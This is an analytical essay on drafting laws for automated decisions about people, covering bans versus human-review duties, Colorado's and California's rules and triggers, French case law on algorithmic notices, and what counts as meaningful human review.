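Under a ban, the deployer has to find an exception before it starts using the software. Without one, it breaches the ban as soon as it issues a decision with no human involvement, even if the decision is correct. A claimant normally has to prove that no person took part, which is hard because only the deployer knows how it reached the decision. The deployer normally has to prove any exception it relies on. The usual remedies are a penalty and a fresh decision by a person.

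Many American bills regulate reliance on the output instead:

> A deployer may not rely solely on an output when it issues an adverse outcome.

Under a duty to review, as under a ban, the deployer must act first, and it breaches the rule when it issues an outcome without the required review. A manager who signs a refusal after reading only the score breaches this duty, whereas under a ban on decisions by software alone the deployer could argue that the manager decided. The claimant has to show what the manager considered, and one extra document in the file may defeat the claim. California's SB 947 avoids this problem by making the employer prove compliance. The best remedy is a fresh decision that disregards the software's output.

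A duty to review on request looks like this:

> If the person affected asks within 60 days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must have a natural person review it and reply in writing within 14 days.

Under a duty to review, the person affected has to act first, and a wrong automated refusal is not itself a breach. The deployer breaks the rule only by ignoring the request, missing the deadline or reviewing the case badly. Colorado's act sets no deadline, so it is hard to say when a failure to respond becomes a breach. A claimant can easily prove that they asked for a review but needs the deployer's records to prove that it was done badly. A court or regulator can order a proper review. Damages could cover losses caused by the delay, but probably not those caused by the original error.

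A duty can also apply earlier:

> The deployer must ensure that a natural person reviews each proposed adverse outcome before it takes effect.

A ban on unreviewed decisions doesn't require the person affected to do anything, or even to know about the software. The breach occurs when an unreviewed outcome takes effect, so the statute should define when an outcome takes effect. Otherwise a benefits agency could call a decision provisional and stop the payments anyway. The claimant can prove the date of the outcome, but the agency holds any record of the review. The best remedy is to suspend the outcome, so that payments continue, or resume with arrears, until someone has reviewed the case.

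California's privacy regulations give the deployer a choice:

> A deployer must decide without software if the person affected asks it to, unless it offers an appeal to a natural person who can change the outcome.

The deployer must tell people whether it offers an opt-out or an appeal, and they must then use that route. A deployer that offers neither is in breach as soon as it uses the software. If a deployer offers an appeal but runs it badly, the statute should remove its exemption from the opt-out and require it to decide the case again without software. The deployer should also have to prove that its appeal met the conditions, since it relies on the appeal to avoid the opt-out.

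Finally, a drafter can join a ban to a duty:

> A deployer must not issue an adverse outcome unless a natural person has examined the primary evidence and independently confirmed the outcome. The person affected may treat an outcome issued in breach as having no effect.

Under a duty to review, the deployer must act first, a breach occurs on a definite date, and the clause specifies what the reviewer has to do. The claimant still doesn't have the record of the review, so the drafter should add a sentence requiring the deployer to prove that the review took place.

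### Verbs and consequences

"Must" and "may not" do not have the same legal meaning everywhere. Britain's Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts government bills, discourages "shall" and suggests "must" for duties. Colorado's statute on interpretation, however, provides that "shall" imposes a duty, while "must" only sets a condition for some consequence. Texas makes a similar distinction. If a drafter copied "the deployer must provide human review" from a British bill into a Colorado one, a court might doubt that the deployer had a duty to provide it.

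Texas law also defines "may not" as a prohibition. Without such a definition, "the deployer may not review every case" could be a prohibition or a prediction, so "must not" is safer.

None of these verbs determines what happens after a breach. English courts used to divide statutory requirements into mandatory ones, whose breach made the resulting act invalid, and directory ones, whose breach did not. In *R v Soneji* (2005), the House of Lords replaced that test by asking whether Parliament intended the breach to make the act invalid. A drafter can avoid a dispute over intent by stating the consequence in the statute.

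### Void decisions in France

Under French public law, a decision that rests solely on automated processing has been void since 1 July 2020 if it doesn't tell the person that it is based on an algorithm. An act of 2016 introduced this notice duty, which covers any decision about a particular person that an authority bases on an algorithm. If the person asks, the authority must also disclose the algorithm's rules and main features. The government guide *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite* (data.gouv.fr, 2020) applies the notice duty even to a spreadsheet or a scoring grid on paper.

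This rule voids a decision because the notice is missing, not because nobody reviewed it. Other French rules provide for review. An authority may decide by algorithm alone only if the person can bring an administrative appeal, and it may not rely solely on the algorithm when it decides that appeal. It also may not decide by algorithm alone if secrecy rules prevent it from disclosing how the algorithm works.

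According to *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025), a Senate committee wanted the sanction to cover decisions that rested only partly on an algorithm. The government instead put it in an article of the data protection act on fully automated decisions. Its reason, stated in *Amendement n° 10* (Assemblée nationale), was that the notice could be a substantial safeguard under Article 22 of the GDPR only for those decisions.

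Ducros and colleagues collected 163 French rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 in which the notice rule came up. All but two concerned social benefits, and most involved agencies reclaiming overpayments from people who suspected they had been checked because of a risk score. Only one court, in Cergy-Pontoise, annulled a decision because the notice was missing. Claimants won dozens of the other cases, at least in part, but on different grounds.

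The courts almost always separated the score that selected a claimant for a check from the decision to reclaim money, which an inspector made afterwards. In eight rulings, they applied the notice rule only to decisions based solely on an algorithm, although the 2016 text has no such limit. In five others, including one from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, they accepted that the algorithm could be part of the basis for a decision. In 37 rulings, the courts added that a decision could be lawful without the notice.

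In five rulings, the courts also faulted the claimant for not proving that an algorithm had played a part, which the missing notice should have disclosed. French administrative courts are not supposed to demand evidence from one party that only the other can hold. Asking the authorities directly did not work well either. Requests for information about 14 algorithms produced six substantive replies and one disclosure, the source code of a program that prioritised jobseekers' emails.

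The EU Court's *SCHUFA* ruling might help French claimants because it treated a credit score as a decision in its own right. Ducros and colleagues caution that the ruling did not treat the score and the refusal that followed as one decision, and suggest that claimants challenge the decision to target them. According to EDRi's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a coalition of 25 organisations is challenging the family benefits fund's scoring algorithm itself before the Conseil d'État. The Conseil d'État does not seem to have ruled yet.

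Voiding a decision helps some people far more than others. If a court voids a demand for repayment, the claimant no longer has to pay unless the agency makes a new, lawful demand. If it voids a refusal, the applicant still has no benefit and needs a new decision by a set deadline, with backdated payment. Voiding an approval would harm the person the rule is meant to protect, so only that person should be able to invoke the breach.

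Voiding a refusal helps a rejected flat applicant even less, because the landlord may already have let the flat to someone else. Damages are then the only useful remedy, and if the sum is fixed, the applicant would not have to prove that a proper review would have got her the flat. A penalty paid to the state may deter the landlord but does not compensate her.

### The case for a ban

A ban protects people who never complain, including those who never received notice of the decision. A regulator can establish a breach from the deployer's procedures without proving that any decision was wrong or that anyone lost money. If the deployer issued 40,000 decisions in the same unlawful way, one case can cover all of them. A deployer that intends to comply also has to hire enough reviewers before it starts making decisions.

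Having to involve a person also slows the deployer down. Huq (2020) points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that full automation makes it cheaper for the state to use its power, and that whether slowing the state down is desirable depends on the activity. For accusations of fraud, it probably is. Michigan's agency would be unlikely to have issued some 40,000 fraud findings in under two years if an official had needed to make each one.

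Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue for keeping people in charge because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not yet ready to handle, and because automated decisions rely too much on what can be quantified. A final human review would do little about either problem if the reviewer saw only the numbers the algorithm used.

A nominal human signature can take a decision outside a ban on solely automated decisions. European regulators refuse to count token approval as human involvement, but a claimant still has to discover that the approval was only a token. The French rulings suggest that courts may accept an official's formal decision without asking how much the software contributed to it.

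Employers and agencies can also get around a ban by using the software at an earlier stage. An employer could have software rank 2,000 applicants and show a recruiter only the top 50. The recruiter then makes a real choice among the 50, and nobody formally rejects the other 1,950. An agency could similarly let software close applications as "incomplete". A drafter can prevent both by defining an adverse outcome to include leaving an application out of consideration, closing it, or failing to decide it within a set time.

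### The case for a duty to review

A duty to review on request costs much less than a ban, because the deployer can let software handle most cases and pay reviewers only for those that people dispute. People who ask for review may also provide facts the software didn't have, such as a pay slip or a doctor's letter.

A duty to review can also specify the evidence the reviewer must open, the authority they need, the deadline and the contents of the reply, whereas a ban on decisions by software alone doesn't set a standard for the person who takes part. Under a duty, the person affected can compare the reply with the statute, which is easier than proving how the deployer reached its decision.

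Review on request is weak because most people don't ask for it, as Michigan's record on appeals shows. In France, one lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, represented the claimant in 90 percent of the cases that Ducros and colleagues collected. He had worked in technology law before specialising in social benefits, and he told the researchers that his personal interest had brought the notice rule into these disputes. If so, many people with the same grounds for complaint probably never raised them.

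Deployers can also discourage requests without breaking the rule, for example by requiring a special form or by warning that a review will take months. A statute should therefore require deployers to treat any objection as a request for review, whatever words the person uses.

Review before a decision takes effect does not depend on anyone requesting it, but it costs far more than review on request and can also fail if reviewers sign off without examining the case. Reviewers who have to clear every refusal by the end of the week may open very few files.

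### What each form costs

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to make 100,000 decisions a year. Of these, 20,000 are adverse, and 2,000 of the adverse decisions are wrong. Reviewers need 15 minutes per case and catch half of the errors in the cases they review.

If reviewers check every adverse decision, they work 5,000 hours, roughly the load of three full-time staff, and correct 1,000 errors. If they review only on request, the result depends on who asks. Suppose 4 percent of the people the software rightly refused ask for review, as do 20 percent of those it wrongly refused. The reviewers then examine 720 correct refusals and 400 wrong ones, taking 280 hours and correcting 200 errors. These figures are invented, and the table shows how much the results change with the assumptions.

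| Assumption changed | Every adverse decision | On request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 hours, 1,000 corrected | 280 hours, 200 corrected |
| Only 4 percent of the wrongly refused ask | 5,000 hours, 1,000 corrected | 200 hours, 40 corrected |
| Half of the wrongly refused ask | 5,000 hours, 1,000 corrected | 430 hours, 500 corrected |
| Reviewers who must check everything catch only 10 percent of errors | 5,000 hours, 200 corrected | 280 hours, 200 corrected |
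| 17,000 of the 20,000 adverse decisions are wrong | 5,000 hours, 8,500 corrected | 880 hours, 1,700 corrected |
| Reviewers also reverse 5 percent of sound refusals | 5,000 hours, 1,000 corrected, 900 new errors | 280 hours, 200 corrected, 36 new errors |

On the original assumptions, each correction takes 5 hours if the agency reviews everything and 1.4 hours if it reviews on request. Review on request takes less time per correction only because people who were wrongly refused ask for it more often than people who were rightly refused. If both groups ask at the same rate, each correction takes 5 hours either way, and review on request corrects fewer errors. A notice that explains the reason for a refusal may therefore matter more than the quality of the reviewers, since people need to know the reason to judge whether the refusal was wrong.

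The average cost per correction can mislead a legislature choosing between review on request and review of everything. Moving from the first to the second takes 4,720 more hours and corrects 800 more errors, or 5.9 hours for each extra correction. At $50 an hour that is $295, which is less than many benefits pay in a month. It would probably not be worth paying to correct a refused store card.

Universal review loses its advantage if reviewers tire. In the example, the two forms correct the same number of errors once the catch rate under universal review falls to 10 percent. Universal review also risks more wrong reversals, because 18,000 of the 20,000 refusals are sound. If reviewers reverse 5 percent of those, they create 900 errors, almost as many as they correct. A legislature may still accept that result for benefits if it believes a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong payment.

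A ban that covered approvals as well as refusals would require people to look at all 100,000 cases, which would take 25,000 hours at the same speed. An opt-out would also take staff time, because people would have to decide those cases without software. If 3 percent of all applicants opted out and each decision took 45 minutes, the agency would spend 2,250 hours on them, eight times as long as review on request would take.

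An agency could also use both forms. Suppose that 4,000 of the adverse decisions end an existing benefit, and that errors are spread evenly. Reviewing all 4,000 before they take effect takes 1,000 hours and corrects 200 errors. Reviewing the other 16,000 on request takes 224 hours and corrects 160. The total is 1,224 hours for 360 corrections. Most of those hours go to people who may already have committed the money to rent.

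### The case against both forms

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that neither people nor courts need a general right to a human decision. He writes about the state's use of machine learning (software that finds patterns in past data) to give people benefits or impose burdens on them. He rejects each of four possible justifications as a general basis for the right.

The most obvious justification for requiring a person is accuracy. The U.S. Supreme Court requires a procedure to keep errors acceptably rare overall, but has not recognised a right to a correct decision in each case. Huq thinks software will often make fewer errors in total on tasks that both people and software can do. If so, requiring a person to do them would give claimants a less accurate procedure.

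A second justification is the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons. Huq replies that American law rarely protects participation for its own sake. Even the right to a lawyer in a criminal trial mostly protects the defendant's choice of someone to speak for them.

A third concerns the quality of the state's reasoning, particularly when it uses general statistics to judge an individual. Huq gives the example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, guesses that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Both are probably right, but only the friend would have noticed a different colour. Penalties based on evidence like the owner's do not deter anyone, because the guess stays the same whatever people do. Huq accepts this but replies that deterrence is the state's interest rather than the claimant's, and that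 the state mostly uses machine learning to predict the future, not to establish what someone did.

That answer does not cover Michigan's program, which did make findings about past conduct. Because the program averaged wages over a quarter, its result was the same whether or not a woman had worked in January. It also did not use machine learning, and its error rate was far too high for anyone to defend it as more accurate than a person.

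The fourth justification is the wider effect of automation on society, including automation bias and the power that software gives to large organisations. Huq doubts that scattered individuals can correct these problems by exercising a right, and thinks they may be too "erratic and uncertain" a safeguard. He prefers frequent audits. In 2020 he saw no strong evidence of automation bias in machine learning. Later experiments have found some, but they strengthen his case for auditing as much as the case for human review, because the reviewers missed the errors.

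Huq does consider software unsuitable where there is too little past data, where nothing measurable corresponds to what matters legally, or where the decision has an ethical component. These limits would support banning automated decisions on particular questions, such as whether a claimant meant to deceive.

Within those limits, Huq tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the software should not rely on flawed training data and should meet common industry standards of performance. Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly, to mean, for example, that about one in ten people given a 10 percent risk score have the predicted outcome. A statute would have to state which meaning it intends. It would also have to choose a measure of fairness because, as Huq notes, the common ways of comparing false-positive rates between groups generally cannot all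 show equality at the same time.

In a later essay, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* (Psyche), he argues that individual appeals can even increase errors. His example is a school where mainly wealthy parents challenge grades that were rightly low, and teachers mistakenly raise some of them. The same can happen in the benefits example. If 10 percent of the rightly refused ask for review but only 2 percent of the wrongly refused do, and reviewers reverse 5 percent of sound refusals, they correct 20 errors and create 90. Coglianese, who reviewed the earlier article in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review), takes it as an argument for better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Green had similar doubts about review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, but he proposed making agencies justify the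 software before they adopt it.

The right that Huq proposes would be hard for one person to enforce. A refused applicant sees a single decision and cannot tell whether the software is wrong in 2 percent of refusals or 20 percent. Even good software also refuses some people wrongly, and they need someone who can correct their own cases. In the benefits example, the software is right 98 percent of the time and still wrongly refuses 2,000 people. A duty to test the software therefore works better as an obligation on the deployer, alongside review on request:

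> At least once a year, a deployer must check a random sample of adverse outcomes against the primary evidence. If more than 5 percent are wrong, it must re-examine every adverse outcome issued since its last satisfactory check.

Suppose the agency carefully checks 400 refusals, spending an hour on each. It should find about 40 errors. If half of these share one cause, as many of Michigan's errors did, fixing it would prevent about 1,000 wrong refusals the following year. Reviewers would correct about the same number by examining every refusal. The 10 percent error rate would also require the agency to re-examine the year's refusals, including those of people who never complained, an expense that an agency with accurate software would avoid.

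With a sample of 400 cases and a true error rate of 10 percent, the measured rate will usually fall between 7 and 13 percent. An agency whose true rate is close to the 5 percent threshold could therefore pass or fail by chance, and might be tempted to draw a second sample if it disliked the first result. The regulator should choose the cases, and the first result should count.

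## Deciding which decisions the law covers

A ban or a duty to review protects people only when the law covers the decisions made about them. The law's trigger does the most to determine who is protected, and a single round of hiring shows how much its wording matters.

### One hiring round under five triggers

Suppose an employer advertises one job and receives 400 applications. Software scores each CV and gives the hiring manager a ranked list. She opens the top 20 files, sees the score beside each, rejects 12 people, interviews 8 and hires one. The system later e-mails a rejection to the other 399 applicants. Nobody opened the files of 380 of them, or 95 percent.

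"Solely" is the narrowest trigger and may miss all 399 rejected applicants. The employer will say that it made one decision, whom to hire, and that a manager made it after reading files and holding interviews. The law would cover the 380 applicants whom software alone rejected only if it treated each rejection as a separate decision.

California's privacy regulations define "replace or substantially replace" as using the output without human involvement, which is much narrower than the phrase sounds. The manager was probably involved enough in the 20 files she read, but she might still fail California's test if nobody had told her what the score measured, because the reviewer must know how to interpret the output. She was not involved in the other 380 decisions, where she knew at most each person's rank.

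"Primarily relies" covers more decisions than "substantially replace," because a manager can take a full part in a decision and still give the score most of the weight. California's SB 947 uses "primarily" for dismissals, and a drafter could borrow it for hiring. It would then cover anyone among the 12 whom the manager rejected mainly because of a low score. That would be hard to prove, because only the manager knows how much weight she gave each factor unless she wrote it down.

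Colorado's trigger, "materially influence", covers the 380 even if the employer made only one decision, because the ranking had already limited that decision to 20 people. The trigger probably also covers the 12, and it may cover the seven who were unsuccessful at interview.

A law that applies to any use of automation in a decision covers everyone subject to that decision, including the person who got the job. Canada's "assists or replaces" and the Platform Work Directive's "taken or supported" come close to this. Unless the law also limits the kind of output that counts, it covers software that only sorts the files by date.

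| Trigger | The 380 nobody read | The 12 read and rejected | The 7 rejected after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Solely" | Only if each rejection is its own decision | No | No |
| "Replace or substantially replace", as California defines it | Only if each rejection is its own decision | Only if the manager could not interpret the score or change the result | As for the 12 |
| "Primarily relies" | Only if each rejection is its own decision | Those rejected mainly for their score | Unlikely |
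| "Materially influence" | Yes | Probably, unless the employer shows otherwise | Possibly, though the interview helps the employer show otherwise |
| Any use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ranking helped the 12 because it got the manager to read their files, and another review could add little. The 380 need the law most, and a drafter who cannot get a broad trigger through the legislature can still cover them by defining "decision" carefully.

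### Decisions made in stages

In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, which analyses Article 22 of the GDPR, Binns and Veale (2021) point out that software alone can decide some people's cases even in a process with plenty of human input overall. Michigan's agency could truthfully have said that investigators took part in its fraud process, although most cases never reached an investigator.

It can also be unclear which step in a chain counts as the decision. An early automated step can rule out a result that the person at the end would have chosen. For example, software may screen out an applicant whom the manager would have hired if she had seen the file. A court that looks only at the final step may ignore the software that did most of the selecting.

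It can also be unclear whether a step counts as significant because of what it could do to anyone or because of what it did to the person concerned. Suppose a lender's software approves the easy applications and sends the rest to loan officers. The software rejects no one, but it seriously affects the people it approves, and every applicant passes through it. Binns and Veale doubt that courts and regulators can find readings that are clear, fair and consistent in many realistic settings. That is a good reason for the legislature to settle the question itself.

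In Britain, ICO's draft guidance reads "decision" broadly. On that approach, an employer cannot safely treat the final choice as the only decision in a hiring round, and the sift that dropped the 380 may need the safeguards in Article 22C. The EU Court took a similar route in *SCHUFA* when it treated a credit score as a decision. But guidance does not bind courts, and *SCHUFA* concerned a score that one company produced and another used. A statute could say directly:

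> If a process has several stages, each stage at which a person leaves the process, or after which nobody considers their case, is a separate decision about that person.

With this clause, even a "solely" trigger would cover the 380. It would not add much paperwork, because each person drops out only once. An employer could still try to avoid coverage by having someone glance at each of the 380 files for a second, so the clause also needs a definition of human review that excludes this.

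### How Colorado tests for influence

Colorado's act covers people dropped at an early stage through its material influence trigger, not its definition of a decision. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a "de minimis", or trivial, factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people or limiting the options.

A rejected applicant cannot know whether either part is true, and a regulator would have to reconstruct what the manager was thinking. The act therefore allows the attorney general's department to write presumptions. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, proposed to presume material influence when three conditions were met:

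- the output was a score, ranking, recommendation or similar result about the individual, or it set a threshold or limited the options
- the decision-maker saw it before or during the decision, or the deployer used it to screen the information that the decision-maker saw
- the outcome was consistent with the output

The words about screening extend coverage to the 380. The Colorado Department of Law's draft rules of the same month, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, include a similar case in which software picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview. Under the draft rules, the employer owes the other 77 a notice.

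Under the August wording, the presumption arose only if the outcome matched the software's output, which excluded some people whom the manager had read about. If she rejected the applicants whom the software ranked third and twentieth, the presumption arose only for the one ranked twentieth, because rejecting the other went against the output.

### Two standards for a trivial factor

The department could not decide in August how small a part an output must play to count as trivial, so it asked for comments on two standards. Under Standard 1, a factor was trivial only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Other factors could matter more without making the output trivial. A deployer could rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker:

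- recorded an independent judgment before the output was available
- never viewed the output
- decided against the output
- applied some other documented and consistent cut-off, such as a minimum grade average

Standard 2 treated any factor that was not "substantial" as trivial. The act might not cover an output if other information played a significantly larger role. To show this, the deployer would present evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, reached a result consistent with it, had authority to decide, and understood the subject.

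For the seven people who failed at interview, the hour's conversation probably played a much larger role than the score, so the employer would not be covered under Standard 2. It would be covered under Standard 1 unless the manager had written down her own view before she saw the score, or could offer other persuasive evidence of independent judgment. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, judged that businesses would find it easier under Standard 2 to argue that their tools fell outside the act.

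Standard 2 also stretches the statute's language. Many factors are more than trivial but less than substantial, and the legislature chose the lower threshold. A court might ask whether the department's power to clarify "de minimis" lets it raise the threshold this far.

Standard 1 was also flawed, because it let a deployer rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker did not view the output. The manager may never have scrolled down to the scores of the 380, so an employer could have used this to rebut the presumption even though being overlooked was what harmed them. The department almost certainly did not intend this, because its presumption expressly covers screening. A drafter who borrows the list should limit Standard 1 to unviewed outputs that also had no effect on what the decision-maker saw.

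### The October draft and the adopted rules

The department chose Standard 2 for its interim draft of 6 October but added some of the evidence listed under Standard 1, such as consistent cut-offs and results that went against the output. According to Mondaq, it also mattered under the draft whether internal materials instructed staff to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the software used data that the decision-maker could not reasonably review. Both factors help a regulator because an employer's training slides are easier to obtain than evidence of what a manager was thinking.

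The October examples were stricter than Standard 2 alone suggests. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes one in which a tool scores candidates for promotion, and the presumption applies even if the manager interviews all of them and reads their files. It also applies to a tool that ranks applicants without scoring them.

The department adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026) quotes a presumption that arises when the output is "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process", but does not mention the condition that the result match the output. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) does not mention it either. It lists three ways an output may influence a decision: the decision-maker reviews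 it, the employer uses it to narrow the information considered, or the employer uses it to decide without meaningful human involvement. The department therefore seems to have dropped the condition, and its redline of 18 November would confirm this.

If so, the change matters to the applicant whom the software ranked third. The earlier drafts did not require the employer to prove anything about her. The presumption in the adopted rule covers her because the manager saw her score, but the employer can cite the mismatch as evidence that it made up its own mind.

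Explicitly mentioning decisions made without meaningful human involvement also fills a gap. The August presumption was framed around a person making the decision, so it fitted badly where nobody did, although such cases could still meet the act's general test.

The evidence needed for a rebuttal is close to Standard 2, but it includes time, which neither August standard mentioned. The person deciding must have independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, with the authority and expertise to do so and "the time reasonably necessary". The 1.2-second reviews reported at Cigna could not meet that test.

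The adopted rules give the example of a hiring manager who looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their scores. The presumption still arises, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review, which she could not do if she simply hired the first name on the list. Staney also quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips, which advises that saying a person made the final decision does not by itself rebut the presumption.

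### The dispute over the presumption

Business groups objected to the trigger throughout. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued in July that "non-de minimis" sets a much lower threshold than California's "replace or substantially replace", and asked the department to raise it. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce on the day of the October hearing, welcomed Standard 2 but criticised the presumption because it "conflates correlation with causation". The presumption covers a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds, so in his view the rule penalises accuracy and weakens the incentive to review at all. He also argued that the presumption ignores the half of the statute that requires the output to affect the outcome.

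A match between an applicant's ranking and the outcome proves little in hiring. When an employer rejects 399 of 400 people, almost any low ranking will match the result, whether or not anyone looked at it. A match would mean more in a field such as lending, where approvals and refusals are more evenly divided.

Consumer groups wanted the department to go further. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay applauded the department for using its rulemaking power. On the day of the October hearing, EPIC and its partners urged stronger rules, and EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified.

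The Chamber's objection has good answers. The presumption only requires the party that holds the evidence to produce it, and does not decide that the score caused the rejection. Without such a presumption, some French courts faulted claimants for failing to prove that an algorithm had played a part. Seeing an algorithm's output can also change a person's decision, as it did in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

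The rule does not remove the incentive to review either, because an employer whose managers study each file and keep a note of it can take those decisions outside the act. The rule mainly burdens managers who review carefully but write nothing down. Staney, who has worked in recruiting for 20 years, cannot remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had decided.

Crenshaw asked the department to strike the match condition and use the rebuttal factors as the test itself. The attorney general would then have had to show that the manager lacked independent information or authority. If the department removed the condition but kept the presumption, the resulting rule addressed his logical point but covers more decisions than the one he opposed.

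Under the presumption, an employer decides for itself whether it could rebut the presumption, and if it thinks so, it sends no notices. The applicant then never learns that software ranked her, and only the attorney general could test the employer's judgment. Neither side's objection addresses this weakness, which a drafter could avoid by using two triggers. Any individual score or ranking in a covered field would require a notice, but only material influence would give a right to human review. To avoid the objection that defeated California's SB 7, the notice should cover only outputs about individuals, not every workplace tool.

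### Serious effects and lists of fields

Most laws also cover only significant decisions. The GDPR and British law apply to decisions in any field that have a legal or similarly significant effect. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) contrasts California's regulations, which cover decisions to provide or deny a service in a listed field, with Colorado's act, which also covers decisions about pay and other terms. Colorado's act covers a decision about price only if it is reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access.

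In one of the August examples, a landlord's software sets a tenant's deposit at $2,500, although others paid as little as $1,500 for a flat of the same size. Colorado's draft treated this as an adverse outcome, but California's wording probably doesn't cover it, because the tenant got the flat. A lender could get around a rule like California's by offering weak applicants loans at a rate nobody would accept instead of refusing them.

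Colorado's condition on price is broader but harder to apply. An extra $1,000 would prevent some tenants from renting but not others, so whether the act covers a deposit may depend on the tenant's savings, which the landlord doesn't know. A drafter could instead use a fixed figure, such as any price more than 10 percent above the standard offer. This would be easier to check, but landlords might then stop publishing a standard offer.

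Businesses can tell from a list of fields whether the law applies to them, but a list leaves gaps. The Austrian customer who was refused a €10 phone contract could invoke the GDPR, which has no list. A Colorado resident in the same position would probably have no right to review unless the contract included a handset paid for in instalments, because phone service is not on Colorado's list.

Colorado's August draft rules did not name debt collection in their definition of financial services, yet in one of their examples a bank relied on software to send overdue card debt to collectors. The adopted rules do cover debt collection, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A legislature can reduce such gaps by listing the fields the law covers and adding any other decision with a similarly significant effect.

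### Exclusions and the loopholes they open

**Fraud and security.** The Colorado General Assembly excluded technologies for fraud prevention, cybersecurity, money-laundering controls and compliance with economic sanctions. The exclusion covers "activities relating to" these technologies, which may include what a company does after the technology flags something, as well as the flagging itself. One of the August draft's model notices tells a customer that the bank has closed their account. If a money-laundering flag led to the closure, the bank could argue that it owes neither a notice nor a review.

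Exempting only the detection method works for most fraud flags, but not when a bank has reported a customer as suspicious, because federal law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report. For those cases, a drafter could copy Britain's rule for the police, under which a person reconsiders the decision without anyone having to request it.

**Summarising tools.** The act excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. Language models make this exclusion important because a manager may read 400 machine-written summaries instead of 400 CVs. A summary that omits an applicant's professional licence can rule her out as surely as a low score. The exclusion could also cover a tool that sorts files into a "priority" folder, since this is arguably just organising them.

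Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) reads the exclusion narrowly and expects most tools that evaluate people to remain covered. The August draft supports that reading because it defined an inference to include any opinion or characterisation by the software. A summary describing someone's leadership experience as "limited" would therefore contain an inference. A drafter could make this explicit by excluding a summary only if it contains no judgment about the person and the decision-maker also opens the original document.

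**Fixed rules.** The Chamber also asked Colorado to exclude tools that apply criteria people set in advance, such as "if-then" cut-offs, arguing that such tools have no discretion. This exclusion would do more damage than the others because it would cover systems like Michigan's MiDAS, which worked by fixed rules. A rule that people chose can still be wrong, and software can apply a sound rule to wrong data. It would be safer to treat a documented cut-off as evidence in rebuttal, provided that the cut-off is not the software's own score.

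Some exclusions for clerical or procedural tasks would let a deployer close an application as incomplete without calling it a refusal. Colorado's act mostly prevents this by excluding narrow procedural tasks only if they make no inference about the person and do not materially influence the decision. The August draft also required a notice listing the missing information when software dropped an applicant for that reason.

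California's regulations apply only to businesses above one of three thresholds: roughly $28 million in annual revenue from 2027, the personal data of 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such data. Colorado's act has no minimum size and also covers nonprofits. It applies even to a small landlord, though the landlord can argue that human review is not commercially reasonable.

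A size limit makes little sense where many small deployers buy the same product. Suppose 500 landlords, each too small for California's rules, use one company's screening tool. An error in it could affect more tenants than an error at the state's largest landlord, but none of the 500 would owe those tenants a review. The developer might owe them nothing either. In August, Colorado's department asked whether a vendor should have any duties when it supplies an exempt customer.

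A legislature that wants to ease the burden on small businesses could exempt them from yearly testing and formal compliance programs but still require them to review decisions on request. That duty already costs less for businesses that turn down fewer people. The legislature could also let a small landlord pay the vendor to provide a reviewer, as long as the reviewer can change the landlord's decision.

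## Defining a review that counts

If a law requires human review without defining it, a court has to decide whether it is enough for a manager to glance at a score and click "confirm" on an automated refusal. The main definitions share several elements but differ in how much the reviewer has to know.

### The definitions compared

The Colorado General Assembly wrote the most detailed definition of human review. The deployer must designate a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained in conducting the review, consider "relevant, available primary evidence", and not "default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors that produced it.

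California's test, which Taft's *Reminder* (2026) sets out, is shorter and serves a different purpose. A business whose reviewers meet it falls outside the regulations, so businesses have a reason to overstate what their reviewers do. In Colorado, a deployer that provides a poor review on request breaks the law.

In Europe, the Working Party's 2018 guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. When a person asks for review, the reviewer must also consider anything that person adds. The ICO's general guidance on AI and data protection, which predates Britain's 2025 reform, says reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation rather than apply it routinely.

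| Element | Colorado's act | California's test | Working Party | ICO's guidance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Approve, modify or override | Make or change the decision | Change the decision | Go against the recommendation |
| Competence | Trained to conduct the review | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Competent to change the decision | Competent to go against the recommendation |
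| Independence from the first decision-maker | Not in the definition | Not in the test | Not in the test | Not in the test |
| Time | Not in the definition | Not in the test | Not in the test | Not in the test |
| Evidence | Relevant, available primary evidence | Any other relevant information | All relevant data, including what the person adds | Input data and additional factors |
| Knowledge of the software | Intended use, limits, input categories, principal factors | Enough to interpret the output | Not specified | Enough to interpret the output |
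| Not deferring | Must not default to the output | Must analyse the output | No token gesture | No routine application |

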